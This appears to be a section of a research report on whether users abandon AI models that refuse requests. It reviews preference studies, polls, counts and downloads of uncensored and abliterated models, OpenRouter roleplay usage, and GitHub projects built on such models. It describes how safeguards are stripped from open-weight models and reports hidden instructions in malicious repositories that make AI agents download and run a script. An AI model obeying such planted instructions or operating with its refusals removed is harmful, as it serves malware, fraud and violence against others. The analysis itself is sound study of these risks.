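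Participants were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2 out of 5. Adding a reason raised the score to 1.9 for people who saw two refusals, but only to 1.4 for those who saw four, a gain that was not statistically significant. Participants did not trust an AI's answers more when it sometimes refused.

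So people dislike being left without an answer even when nobody has judged their request. This probably explains part of the penalty for ethical refusals in Chatbot Arena, but not why they are penalised more than technical ones. The participants in this experiment hadn't chosen the questions and didn't have to act on the answers, so false answers mattered less to them than they would in real life.

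### Whether people leave the conversation

Zheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would use the chatbot again, but people don't always do what they say they will. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations with 15 models to examine what people did after a refusal. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical prompt in another. Comparing what users did next in the two cases is close to running an experiment.

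Kireyev obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A simple comparison of refused and answered prompts can be badly misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. For the model Koala-13B, such a comparison gives a drop of 21 points, but adjusting for the content of the prompts reduces the estimate to 3.

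The effect also depends on who is using the model. The penalty for a refusal by GPT-4o was 7.6 points in a general sample of conversations and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for its risky prompts. Some users who continue a conversation after a refusal are dissatisfied and still trying to get an answer. In one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of the messages that users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

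Someone who abandons a conversation may still return to the same chatbot the next day. Kireyev didn't measure whether people stopped using a service, and warns that the users in these datasets tend to be enthusiasts and testers. Evidence that users switch services has to come from cases where a company changed its rules.

### What people tell pollsters

In April 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,082 adult US citizens whether "publicly available AI tools should or should not be allowed to do" various things (YouGov, *AI Usage*, 2026). The respondents came from a volunteer panel, and YouGov weighted the sample to resemble the population. Each person saw 10 of 15 items, and six of the 15 items appear below.

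| Use | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Give instructions for making illegal drugs | 4% | 86% |
| Generate hate speech against protected groups | 5% | 85% |
| Give instructions for making weapons | 7% | 76% |
| Give medical information without a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan | 27% | 54% |
| Give personalised legal advice | 27% | 45% |
| Offer advice on investments and finance | 39% | 34% |

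Support for limits is overwhelming when the danger to other people is obvious, but much weaker for advice that mainly puts the user at risk. The question is imperfect evidence about refusals because it leaves open whether the government or the company would impose the limit, and it omits drawbacks such as a model mistakenly refusing a novelist's harmless question about weapons. None of the 15 items covers sexual or violent fiction.

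Other American polls from 2026 asked about AI policy more generally. In May, 77% of registered voters in a Fox News poll considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In June, the 1,007 likely voters surveyed for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults in February, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, for ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). That survey concerned military uses and surveillance, so it provides little evidence about chatbots that refuse their own users' requests.

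Support for limits also coexists with distrust of whoever would set them. *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), a poll for the free-speech organisation FIRE, found that 72% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about everyday uses of AI, and the same share were concerned about government regulation.

### How people can dislike refusals and still want limits

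These findings needn't conflict, because users know their own purposes but not those of strangers. Someone can want AI tools to refuse strangers who ask how to make a weapon, and still be annoyed when a chatbot won't explain how their grandfather's rifle works.

The polls and the preference tests also cover different requests and different people. YouGov asked about drugs and weapons, while many of the refusals that Arena voters disliked concerned jokes and games. In the YouGov poll, 31% of respondents never used AI tools, whereas everyone who votes in Chatbot Arena is using one. In the same poll, 30% had asked AI for health advice and 54% thought AI tools should not provide even general medical information. Some respondents may be in both groups, but the groups could also be largely separate.

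The market-pressure claim depends partly on which explanation is right. If the same people want limits on others but not on themselves, they might vote for a law that makes every chatbot refuse dangerous requests, but choose the least restrictive chatbot until the law passes. Public support for limits would then do little to keep a strict developer from losing customers. If people mainly dislike badly targeted refusals, the developer can win them back by targeting refusals better. That would probably help a good deal, since OpenAI's filter didn't flag most of the prompts that drew ethical refusals in the Arena. It probably wouldn't remove the penalty entirely, because refusals usually failed to win even on the prompts the filter did flag.

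## Counts of uncensored models, their downloads and their removal by hosts

If many people dislike refusals and removing them costs a few dollars, uncensored models should be plentiful and widely used. Researchers have looked for them mainly on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open weights. The site had more than 18 million users and over 3 million models when the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Uploaders put each model in a repository, a page with the model's files and usually a description.

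A count of repositories is good evidence on link B because it shows how easily people can find a model without refusals. To estimate how many people use one (link C), researchers have to rely on download counts, which are hard to interpret.

### Three counts of the same website

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, studied uncensored models because criminals use them. They gathered 17,104 candidates from existing lists and from searches for terms such as "uncensored" and the names of well-known models. They then trained a classifier to identify the uncensored ones from their descriptions and their links to other models and training data. A model built from an uncensored one and trained on harmful data probably refuses little, but a keyword search would miss it if its description didn't mention this. On 2,436 models that the researchers had already labelled, the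 classifier was 98.9% accurate and keyword matching was 74.2% accurate.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, relied on keywords that include "uncensored" and "abliterat", but also "unlock", "freed" and "roleplay". Role-play models are trained to stay in character during a conversation. Some rarely refuse requests because their makers wanted erotic or violent stories, but a model can be good at playing a pirate or a job interviewer without any change to its refusals. Sokhansanj filtered out image generators and other unrelated types of model but kept ambiguous cases, so the total includes an unknown number of models whose refusals nobody had changed.

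The AI security company 10a Labs published the most recent of the three counts in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and also went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 then rejected 30% of the 17,727 candidates as false matches and sorted the rest into originals (whose makers had removed the refusals themselves), repackaged copies, and merges (which blend several models into one). Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown.

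| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Repositories | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Compressed versions among them | 8,647 | about 4,600 | 8,164 |
| The rest | 2,951 | about 4,000 | 3,471 originals, 547 merges, 178 datasets |
| Downloads | 15,461 each on average | 43.1 million in total | not reported |

The totals differ by several thousand, but compressed versions make up more than half of each. Without them, all three counts come to roughly 3,000 or 4,000 models. The split for Sokhansanj is approximate because it is based on a single file format that is popular for compressed models. The close agreement is partly luck, because 10a Labs counted only repositories published since January 2024, whereas Lin and colleagues went back to 2022.

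The 8,608 repositories of uncensored models that Sokhansanj counted were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million on Hugging Face at the time.

WYSU reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, gives more than 6,500 for July, counting models with any of three labels for removed safeguards. Both figures are well below the 10a Labs total from March, probably because they depend on labels that many uploaders don't use. They also can't be read as a trend, since the July figure covers three labels and is barely higher than the May figure for one.

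### Tests of whether the models refuse less

A model's name may not match its behavior, so two of the studies tested samples of models. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful questions to 84 models they had classed as uncensored and 22 they had classed as censored. The uncensored models responded without refusing 69% of the time, and the censored ones 23%. An AI judge rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.2 for the uncensored models and 1.9 for the censored ones.

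Lin and colleagues conclude that all 84 models were uncensored, but most people would not expect an uncensored model to decline three requests in ten. The researchers counted refusals by searching the replies for 227 stock phrases, so their count may be too high. The models responded to 89% of questions about malware but only 40% of those about adult content.

The same tests allow a rough comparison of the ways to make an uncensored model. Abliterated models responded to 68% of the questions, compared with 13% for the models they were made from. Fine-tuned models responded to 78%, compared with 21% for theirs. Compressed copies responded to 68% and their uncompressed parents to 72%, so a compressed copy behaves nearly the same as the uncompressed one.

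Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and 5 ordinary ones on 50 requests. The altered models complied with 80.0% of requests on average and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its compliance grades matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300. About 3% of the altered models' replies were nonsense or errors. Model size made no consistent difference to compliance, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as much larger ones.

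These results don't show that all 8,608 repositories contain uncensored models. Of the 20 altered models tested, 18 had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names and none had "roleplay", so the test covered the repositories most likely to contain uncensored models. Many of the requests concerned fraud, violence or discrimination, but Sokhansanj also included some that would break Chinese rules on political content, such as a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, which few people outside China would consider unsafe. Compliance with plainly harmful instructions rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

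Safeguards can be removed more completely from newer models. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's September 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China. After the researchers removed its safety restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

In April 2026 the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. NCITE's Samuel Hunter told NPR, in the report that WYSU republished, that the tone of the answers worried him more than the information in them. Some models cheerfully encouraged a user's plan to build a bomb, which Hunter feared could draw an isolated person further in. This tone plausibly results from removing a model's refusals but not its training as a friendly, helpful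 assistant. A demonstration can show that a model is able to respond this way, but not how often it does.

### Growth after removal became automatic

Lin and colleagues found 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including copies. Sokhansanj saw growth slow by the summer of 2025 and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable models for people to alter.

In November 2025, a free program reduced abliteration to a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the program's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had published at least one original rose from about 640 to 1,055.

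The program probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, other methods still produced a substantial number:

338 a month × 46% ≈ 155 a month

This is well above the earlier average of 89. Some of these models may also have come from the program, because 21% of all originals had no information about how their makers removed the refusals. But the earlier average covers nearly two years, and output may have been well above 89 by the end of that period.

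The growth shows how strongly supply responds when safeguards become easier to remove, which supports link B. It is weak evidence of demand, because altering a model with the program takes so little effort that people can publish the results without waiting for anyone to want them. One account used the program to alter models from 72 families in 79 days. People who used the program published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who used one common type of fine-tuning.

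One sign of demand is that the account that publishes the most repackaged copies has a public request system, which received about 3,000 discussions over two years. These could come from a fairly small group of enthusiasts.

Most of the altered models are small. In the 10a Labs count, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion weights, and the most common size in Sokhansanj's count was about 8 billion, which a good home graphics card can run. Larger models are now available too. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker found unrestricted versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, another leading Chinese model, though few people own the hardware to run them.

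People also remove safeguards from whatever good models developers have recently released. The share of new uncensored repositories built on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these models came from Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. Some of the most productive accounts still work mainly with Western models.

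### What the download totals contain

Downloads look like the obvious way to get from supply to use. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 per model, which implies a very large total:

11,598 models × 15,461 downloads ≈ 179 million downloads

But the ten most downloaded models account for about 85 million of these, or 47%. Mistral-7B-v0.1 has the most, with 20 million. It is a base model, with no safety training to remove. GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo, all older base models, are also in the top ten. Together these five base models have about 50 million downloads, 28% of the implied total. Two more of the ten are Mistral's own assistant models, which have another 23 million between them.

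Lin and colleagues include base models because they define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, whatever the reason. This definition suits a study of cybercrime, since a criminal can use a model that was never trained to refuse. But a programmer who downloads Mistral-7B-v0.1 to build a tool for summarising contracts is not expressing an opinion about refusals, so downloads of base models are not evidence that people are leaving restricted models for unrestricted ones.

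Without the top ten, the average falls to about 8,100 downloads. A few popular models still raise it far above what a typical model receives. Only 7.9% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

Sokhansanj's total is much lower, at 43.1 million downloads, although the count of models is only about a quarter smaller. Download figures were missing for 837 repositories, so the true total is somewhat higher. The recorded total, which covers thousands of uncensored and role-play models, is only about 12% more than the 38.4 million downloads Sokhansanj gives for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model of the kind that people run at home.

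None of the three studies compares the ordinary and uncensored versions of the same model, which would be a better test of link C. Sokhansanj's figures allow a rough comparison. The 43.1 million downloads are spread over models from Meta, Alibaba, Google, Mistral and others, so the uncensored versions of Qwen2.5-7B account for only part of them. Unless that part is improbably large, people downloaded the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B far more often.

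Download figures would be a poor measure of the number of users even if every model were correctly classified. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people download a model. Sokhansanj points out that anyone who moves to a new computer or rents a new cloud machine has to download the model again. People also try several models and keep one or none.

Much of the download traffic is automatic. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's own download records from June 2020 to August 2025, used a stricter count than the public one, with at most one download per user, model and day. Even under this count, a program that fetches a model every morning for a year adds 365 downloads. The study found that old models had a disproportionate number of downloads, many of them from outdated software that loads a model automatically and never really uses it. For example, one popular program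 for running models downloads OPT-125M, a small model from 2022, as part of its automatic tests.

To limit this problem, the study's main analysis excludes downloads made more than a year after a model's release. The same rule would remove most of the GPT-Neo and GPT-J downloads from Lin's total. The smallest GPT-Neo, which is the same size as OPT-125M, has 5.7 million downloads, and probably few of them come from people who chat with it.

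The study recorded 2.2 billion downloads of models of all kinds. Sokhansanj's 43.1 million would be about 2% of that, but the real share is probably lower because his figure comes from the looser public count.

Download counts can also understate use. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. In October 2025 this was apparently rare for uncensored models: Sokhansanj found only one among 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. People also get models from other websites or from friends, and Hugging Face has no record of this. Downloads also don't measure how much someone uses a model afterwards, so a person who talks to an uncensored model every day for a year may count once, the same as a person who deletes it after five minutes.

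The download evidence for link C is therefore weak. It rules out the possibility that anywhere near 179 million people have chosen a model for its lack of refusals, but it can't show whether the true number is in the tens of thousands or the millions.

### A few publishers and many copies

Many people publish uncensored models, but a small number supply most of what others download. In Sokhansanj's data, 1,303 accounts hosted the 8,608 repositories. Five of them received 60.6% of the downloads, and twenty received 85.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the first figure for the top 5% of accounts, but the detailed results make clear that it means five accounts.)

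10a Labs found that many people remove refusals from models, but a few accounts do much of the repackaging. Of those who published an original model with its refusals removed, 61% published only one. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies. Only 24% of the people who made originals also repackaged models. The repackagers mostly take whatever others have made public and convert it with largely automatic systems, apparently without any agreement with the people who made the originals.

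There were about 2.4 copies for every original, but this average doesn't represent a typical model. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, more than nine each. Everyone else's originals averaged about 1.9 copies, and many obscure ones may have none.

Sources disagree about how much people use compressed copies. 10a Labs argues that a model becomes practical for most users only when someone compresses it and puts it where popular software can fetch it. Sokhansanj reached nearly the opposite conclusion, since compressed versions made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. That low share is hard to reconcile with Sokhansanj's finding that the most active account received 21.5% of all downloads, because 10a Labs identifies the same account as the largest producer of compressed copies. Sokhansanj used incomplete labels to identify compressed models,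 so the 10.1% may well be too low.

The copies survive the deletion of an original because they are stored in other people's accounts, and often on other websites. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five smaller hosts and found 3,826 of them, or 33%. ModelScope, a Chinese site, had 1,670 of the models, although the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there, according to Sokhansanj. After Lin and colleagues reported their findings to the hosts, two of the five, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements.

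KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that analysts at Malspark found five repositories with malicious files, at least four of them advertised as uncensored or abliterated. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November 2026. On the same day, KIberblick found one of the files still available from Ollama, another popular source of models for home computers. The file had the same digital fingerprint as the Hugging Face copy, and its page showed 173 downloads.

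This also points to a risk that laboratory tests of link B don't measure, since someone who wants a model without refusals usually has to trust a stranger's upload. Hugging Face works with a company that scans models for malicious code, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, but the five repositories were still public. A cautious user might prefer a well-known developer's model, even with its refusals.

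10a Labs reports that the second-largest repackaging account disappeared from Hugging Face, with all its models, after the researchers had collected their data. The account had published 936 copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs says that these persist elsewhere as further copies, but it doesn't say how many do, or whether Hugging Face removed the account or the owner closed it.

When a host deletes models, only some of them may remain available elsewhere. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. If all 5,000 models in the title came from the deleted set, they were at most a tenth of it. Others may have moved to places nobody searched, but a mass deletion can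 evidently make many models harder to find.

Even deleting every uncensored version of a language model would not achieve much on its own, because anyone with the ordinary weights could remove the safeguards again in minutes or hours. Hosts can mainly affect convenience, which still matters because most people would rather download a finished model than make one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar point to Stokel-Walker. He said determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering the results to everyone.

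10a Labs suggests that acting against a few repackagers would reduce supply more than acting against the many people who make the originals. This is true of the current market, but repackaging takes little effort and is largely automatic, so others could probably replace anyone who was banned. The same accounts also convert many ordinary models, and people with no interest in uncensored models rely on those conversions.

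### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face has no simple rule against uncensored models. Stokel-Walker explains that its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Because the policy depends largely on purpose, it is hard to apply to abliteration, which makes a model more willing to answer almost everything. Someone who removes a model's refusals hasn't necessarily designed it for any of the prohibited purposes.

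Other parts of the policy give the company more discretion. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary from a site that tracks companies' terms, says uploaders must reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could help generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Under a strict reading, most uncensored models might breach this rule, since few of their makers add any new protection. The company can remove content and suspend accounts. It can also act case by case on material outside the listed categories, and ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria for such decisions.

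According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face relies on users to report uncensored models and doesn't look for them itself. They also found that 1,916 of the 11,598 models they studied (16.5%) carried the label "Not-For-All-Audiences", which they took to mean that Hugging Face had flagged them as violating its policy.

The 16.5% is closer to a measure of how many uploaders warn their visitors than of how strictly Hugging Face enforces its policy. According to ConductAtlas, contributors can add the label to their own models. Visitors then see a warning, which Hugging Face says they can click past or switch off in their settings. Staff sometimes intervene, as when davanstrien proposed the label for one repository in *Add not-for-all-audiences tag*. The label doesn't mean that a model breaks the rules, and it doesn't stop anyone from downloading the model. An uploader might also use it because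 a model writes erotica, whether or not anyone has altered its refusals.

The company does remove some models. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised as abliterated for offensive hacking. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same person still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions before downloading the files. The uploader claimed this version refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people's models whose descriptions openly mentioned offensive hacking were also still available. The makers of one claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware and programs that secretly record what people type.

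Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left the others. The removed model and the related model it left up may have differed in little more than their descriptions. If so, the rule affects how people advertise uncensored models more than whether they can publish them.

Enforcement looks uneven for other kinds of model as well. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises AI Forensics' tests of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven produced fake nude images when testers made no attempt to get around safeguards. These tools harm other people much more clearly than a chatbot that has lost its refusals, so Hugging Face is unlikely to be stricter about the chatbots.

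People who know the technology disagree about what a host should do. Andy Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." The developer of the automatic removal program argued that abliteration merely turns a model into "an answering machine". According to the NPR report on WYSU's site, he is working to keep the program available in case sites such as Hugging Face start removing abliterated models.

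The sale to Nvidia could change Hugging Face's incentives. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced a price of $12.93 billion and promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform for models "from every model builder". Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the selection wide, because many people run open models on its chips. But a large public company also has more to lose than a smaller one if customers, courts or governments blame it for what it hosts. Askell and colleagues expected such pressures to favour safety when companies bear the cost of harm. If Hugging Face became stricter, uncensored models would be harder to find, which would weaken link B somewhat even if safeguards were as easy to remove as before.

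## Usage records and what people do with less restricted models

Usage records are better evidence than downloads of whether many users move to unrestricted models (link C), because they show which models people keep using and roughly what for. However, the largest records mostly cover ordinary open models, which may be less restricted than ChatGPT or Claude but have not had their refusals removed.

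### Roleplay on OpenRouter

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, which sells access to open and closed models. Most of the data covers November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The researchers never saw what people wrote. OpenRouter ran a Google classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and replies, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. The researchers grouped its labels into categories such as programming, translation and roleplay. They counted prompts labelled as adult content under roleplay, although the web version of the study by Aubakirova and colleagues lists these as a separate category.

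Open models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Roleplay made up about 52% of their use, and programming another 15–20%. Multiplying the first two shares gives a rough estimate of how much of OpenRouter's traffic was roleplay on open models:

33% of tokens × 52% ≈ 17%

This estimate is probably too high. The one-third share for open models is from late 2025, and their average over the whole year was about 27%, which would lower the estimate to 14%. The researchers also excluded uncategorized prompts from most of their analyses, so roleplay may be less than 52% of all open-model use. Roleplay's maximum possible share is also lower in later data. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses OpenRouter records up to October 2026, in which programming accounts for half of classified tokens and technology for a fifth. Roleplay on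 open and closed models combined shares the remaining 30% with nine other categories.

Token counts are also a poor measure of the number of people using a model. A chat program normally resends the earlier conversation with every new message, so one person with a long-running story can use more tokens than hundreds of people asking short questions.

The classifier labelled nearly 60% of roleplay tokens as role-playing games, 15.6% as resources for writers and 15.4% as adult content, so most of this roleplay is not openly sexual. If the adult share is the same for open models, adult roleplay on them was under 3% of OpenRouter's traffic. The true share could be higher, because the classifier would probably give a different label to a story that turns sexual after the first 1,000 characters.

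The study's most relevant finding for link C is a change over time. In May 2025 closed models handled about 70% of roleplay tokens, but by late in the year they handled only 42%. Open models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%, and Chinese ones from 8% to about 15%. (A caption in the study instead describes roleplay as split evenly between Chinese and other open models, so the last two figures are uncertain.)

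This looks like users leaving closed models, but a provider can lose share without losing any users. Closed models' roleplay traffic shrank only if total roleplay grew by less than two thirds:

70% ÷ 42% ≈ 1.67

Aubakirova and colleagues don't report how fast roleplay grew. OpenRouter as a whole was growing very quickly, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that revenue on the platform rises about twelvefold in the year after a typical leading model appears. So closed models may well have kept their roleplay users while open models attracted most of the new ones, which would still matter to a company competing for growth.

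### Fewer filters or lower prices

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for roleplay partly because these models are "often less constrained by content filters". They didn't test this, and elsewhere in the study they give another explanation: roleplay users are sensitive to cost, and open models are cheap.

After discounts for repeated text, customers paid an average of $0.39 per million tokens for DeepSeek V3, a popular open model, and $1.94 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, about five times as much. Someone who chats with a character for hours every evening would notice that difference. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data up to April 2026, finds that open models earn only about 15% of the money spent there, although their share of tokens is roughly three times as large.

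A promotion by xAI also suggests that price affects which models people use for roleplay. For most of 2025, programming often made up more than 80% of the use of xAI's closed models on OpenRouter. In late November, when some consumer apps offered an xAI model for free, roleplay's share rose noticeably. The offer presumably brought in many people who did not want to pay for a model, whatever its rules.

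But price can't fully explain why people used DeepSeek for roleplay. Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.15 per million tokens, less than half as much as DeepSeek V3, yet roleplay isn't among the main uses of Google's models. Roleplay and casual conversation often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's use. Roleplay users may have preferred DeepSeek because it refused less often, wrote livelier prose, or remembered characters better.

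Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of programming tokens in nine weeks, but takes seven months to lose half its share of roleplay tokens. People who roleplay evidently care less about having the most capable model. This fits the price explanation, since older models are often good enough and cheap. People may also become attached to a model's style, or stop looking once they find one that rarely refuses.

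The removal of safeguards was rarely what drew people to these open models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj counted only one uncensored model among OpenRouter's 529. A wider definition would add some roleplay models that rarely refuse, but data from Zhang and colleagues suggest an upper limit on the uncensored share of traffic. They matched OpenRouter's traffic to the models that an independent company benchmarks, and the unmatched models have received between 3% and 19% of tokens since mid-2024. These are mostly small models and versions fine-tuned by hobbyists, and one would expect the uncensored models to be among them. Many hobbyist versions were not made to reduce refusals, so the uncensored share is probably well below these figures.

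People also use open models for reasons other than avoiding refusals, as the success of gpt-oss shows. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extensive safety training before releasing its weights in August 2025. By the end of November it had handled 1.65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, which put OpenAI fifth among developers of open models, even though most of the others had been counted for a full year. The larger version was also among the five most used reasoning models, open or closed. But Aubakirova and colleagues mention gpt-oss mainly when discussing programming, where refusals are rare, so its popularity is weak evidence of what roleplay users want.

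Comparing how much roleplay gpt-oss and DeepSeek attract at similar prices would be more informative. If people avoided gpt-oss for roleplay but not for programming, refusals would be a likelier explanation than cost, although the two models' writing styles also differ. Such comparisons are becoming easier because open models are no longer always cheaper than closed ones. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that running a standard set of tests in mid-2026 cost $640 on xAI's closed Grok 4.5, $712 on the open GLM-5.2 and $2,437 on the open Kimi K3. If roleplay users paid extra for an open model when a good closed one was cheaper, price could not explain their choice.

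OpenRouter's more recent pages don't settle the matter. In December 2026, two DeepSeek models and Hy4 flash, all mainstream, topped OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage*, but that list ranks models by total use, most of which may be programming. Roleplay use is also concentrated in a single app. In OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings*, a 2026 list of roleplay apps, Janitor AI, where people create characters and chat with them, accounts for 31.2 billion of the roughly 63 billion tokens used by the 18 apps listed. A change in that site's default settings or advice could shift the market shares of several models even if few users had formed a view about filters.

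### ChatGPT and other mass-market records

OpenRouter has an unusual customer base, which Zhang and colleagues describe as mainly app developers who want to be able to switch models, and as the part of the market most sensitive to price and ability. Its records don't cover the apps that AI companies run themselves, which most people use.

The best evidence on ChatGPT use comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists and OpenAI staff. They had an AI system classify a representative sample of conversations so that no person had to read them. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had used ChatGPT, and more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations.

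*What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, the United Nations University's summary of the study, reports that games and roleplay together make up only 0.4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. Programming accounts for 4.2% of messages, compared with more than half of recent tokens on OpenRouter, so the two services seem to have very different users.

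Even 0.4% is a lot of messages on a service of this size:

2.5 billion messages a day × 0.4% = 10 million a day

The small share may understate demand for unrestricted roleplay, because ChatGPT often refused sexual roleplay during the study period and people who went elsewhere for it are missing from the data. Some roleplay may also have been counted in other categories, such as writing fiction. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 11% of use in a much broader category, "Expressing", which covers personal reflection, exploration and play. That category should include nearly all roleplay, but also much else.

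*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the most recent study of ChatGPT conversations, similarly found that participants mostly treated ChatGPT as an adviser or assistant. It acted as a companion in 13.7% of text exchanges and 35.2% of voice exchanges. Companionship is a much broader category than character roleplay, and neither requires a model without refusals.

Researchers can also read public conversation logs such as WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. These logs show what people typed, which OpenRouter's labels and OpenAI's categories do not. But WildChat's users got free, anonymous access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. This probably attracted people who wanted to write things they wouldn't put under their own names, and kept away people with confidential work. The logs are therefore useful for studying how people respond to a refusal,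 but unreliable for estimating how common any kind of request is.

### What developers build with uncensored models

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found 1,643 projects that used an uncensored model, recommended one or had one as the default. Lin and colleagues found 229 such projects on GitHub and confirmed that 52 websites offering uncensored services ran on uncensored models.

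| | 10a Labs, GitHub | Lin and colleagues, GitHub | Lin and colleagues, websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,643 | 229 | 52 |
| General uncensored chat | 37% | the main use | 29% |
| Sexual roleplay | 5% | 5% | 71% |
| Hacking or security | 16% | none judged malicious | 19% |
| Judged malicious | 25% | 6% | 83% |

The websites differ so much from the GitHub projects largely because of how Lin and colleagues found them. They searched five general directories of AI tools for terms suggesting a lack of censorship, and took everything listed in two directories devoted to sexual chatbots, so sexual roleplay was bound to be common. They also had to identify the model behind each website, and could do so for only 65 of the 188 candidates. Sexual roleplay is an established use of uncensored models, since 37 of the 52 websites offer it, but its share of all use can't be estimated from this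 sample.

Both groups found that around 5% of projects on GitHub involve sexual roleplay, but they disagree about what share are malicious, partly because they define the term differently. Lin and colleagues count sexual roleplay and stories as malicious, and these make up all 14 of the malicious projects they found on GitHub. 10a Labs counts projects designed for hacking, fraud or malware, and any whose content specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which could include a good deal of harmless fiction. 10a Labs searched for application keywords as well as model names, which may have turned up more hacking tools.

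The methods also differ in quality. Two security professionals reviewed the GitHub projects in Lin and colleagues' study and agreed on most of them, whereas 10a Labs had an AI model sort the projects it found and did not check the results, as with its count of models. It classed the other 75% of projects as ambiguous, while Lin and colleagues thought most of theirs had benign purposes. The 25% is therefore better read as a rough estimate than a minimum. Some of the projects 10a Labs found are plainly dangerous, including nine that it describes as dedicated malware generators.

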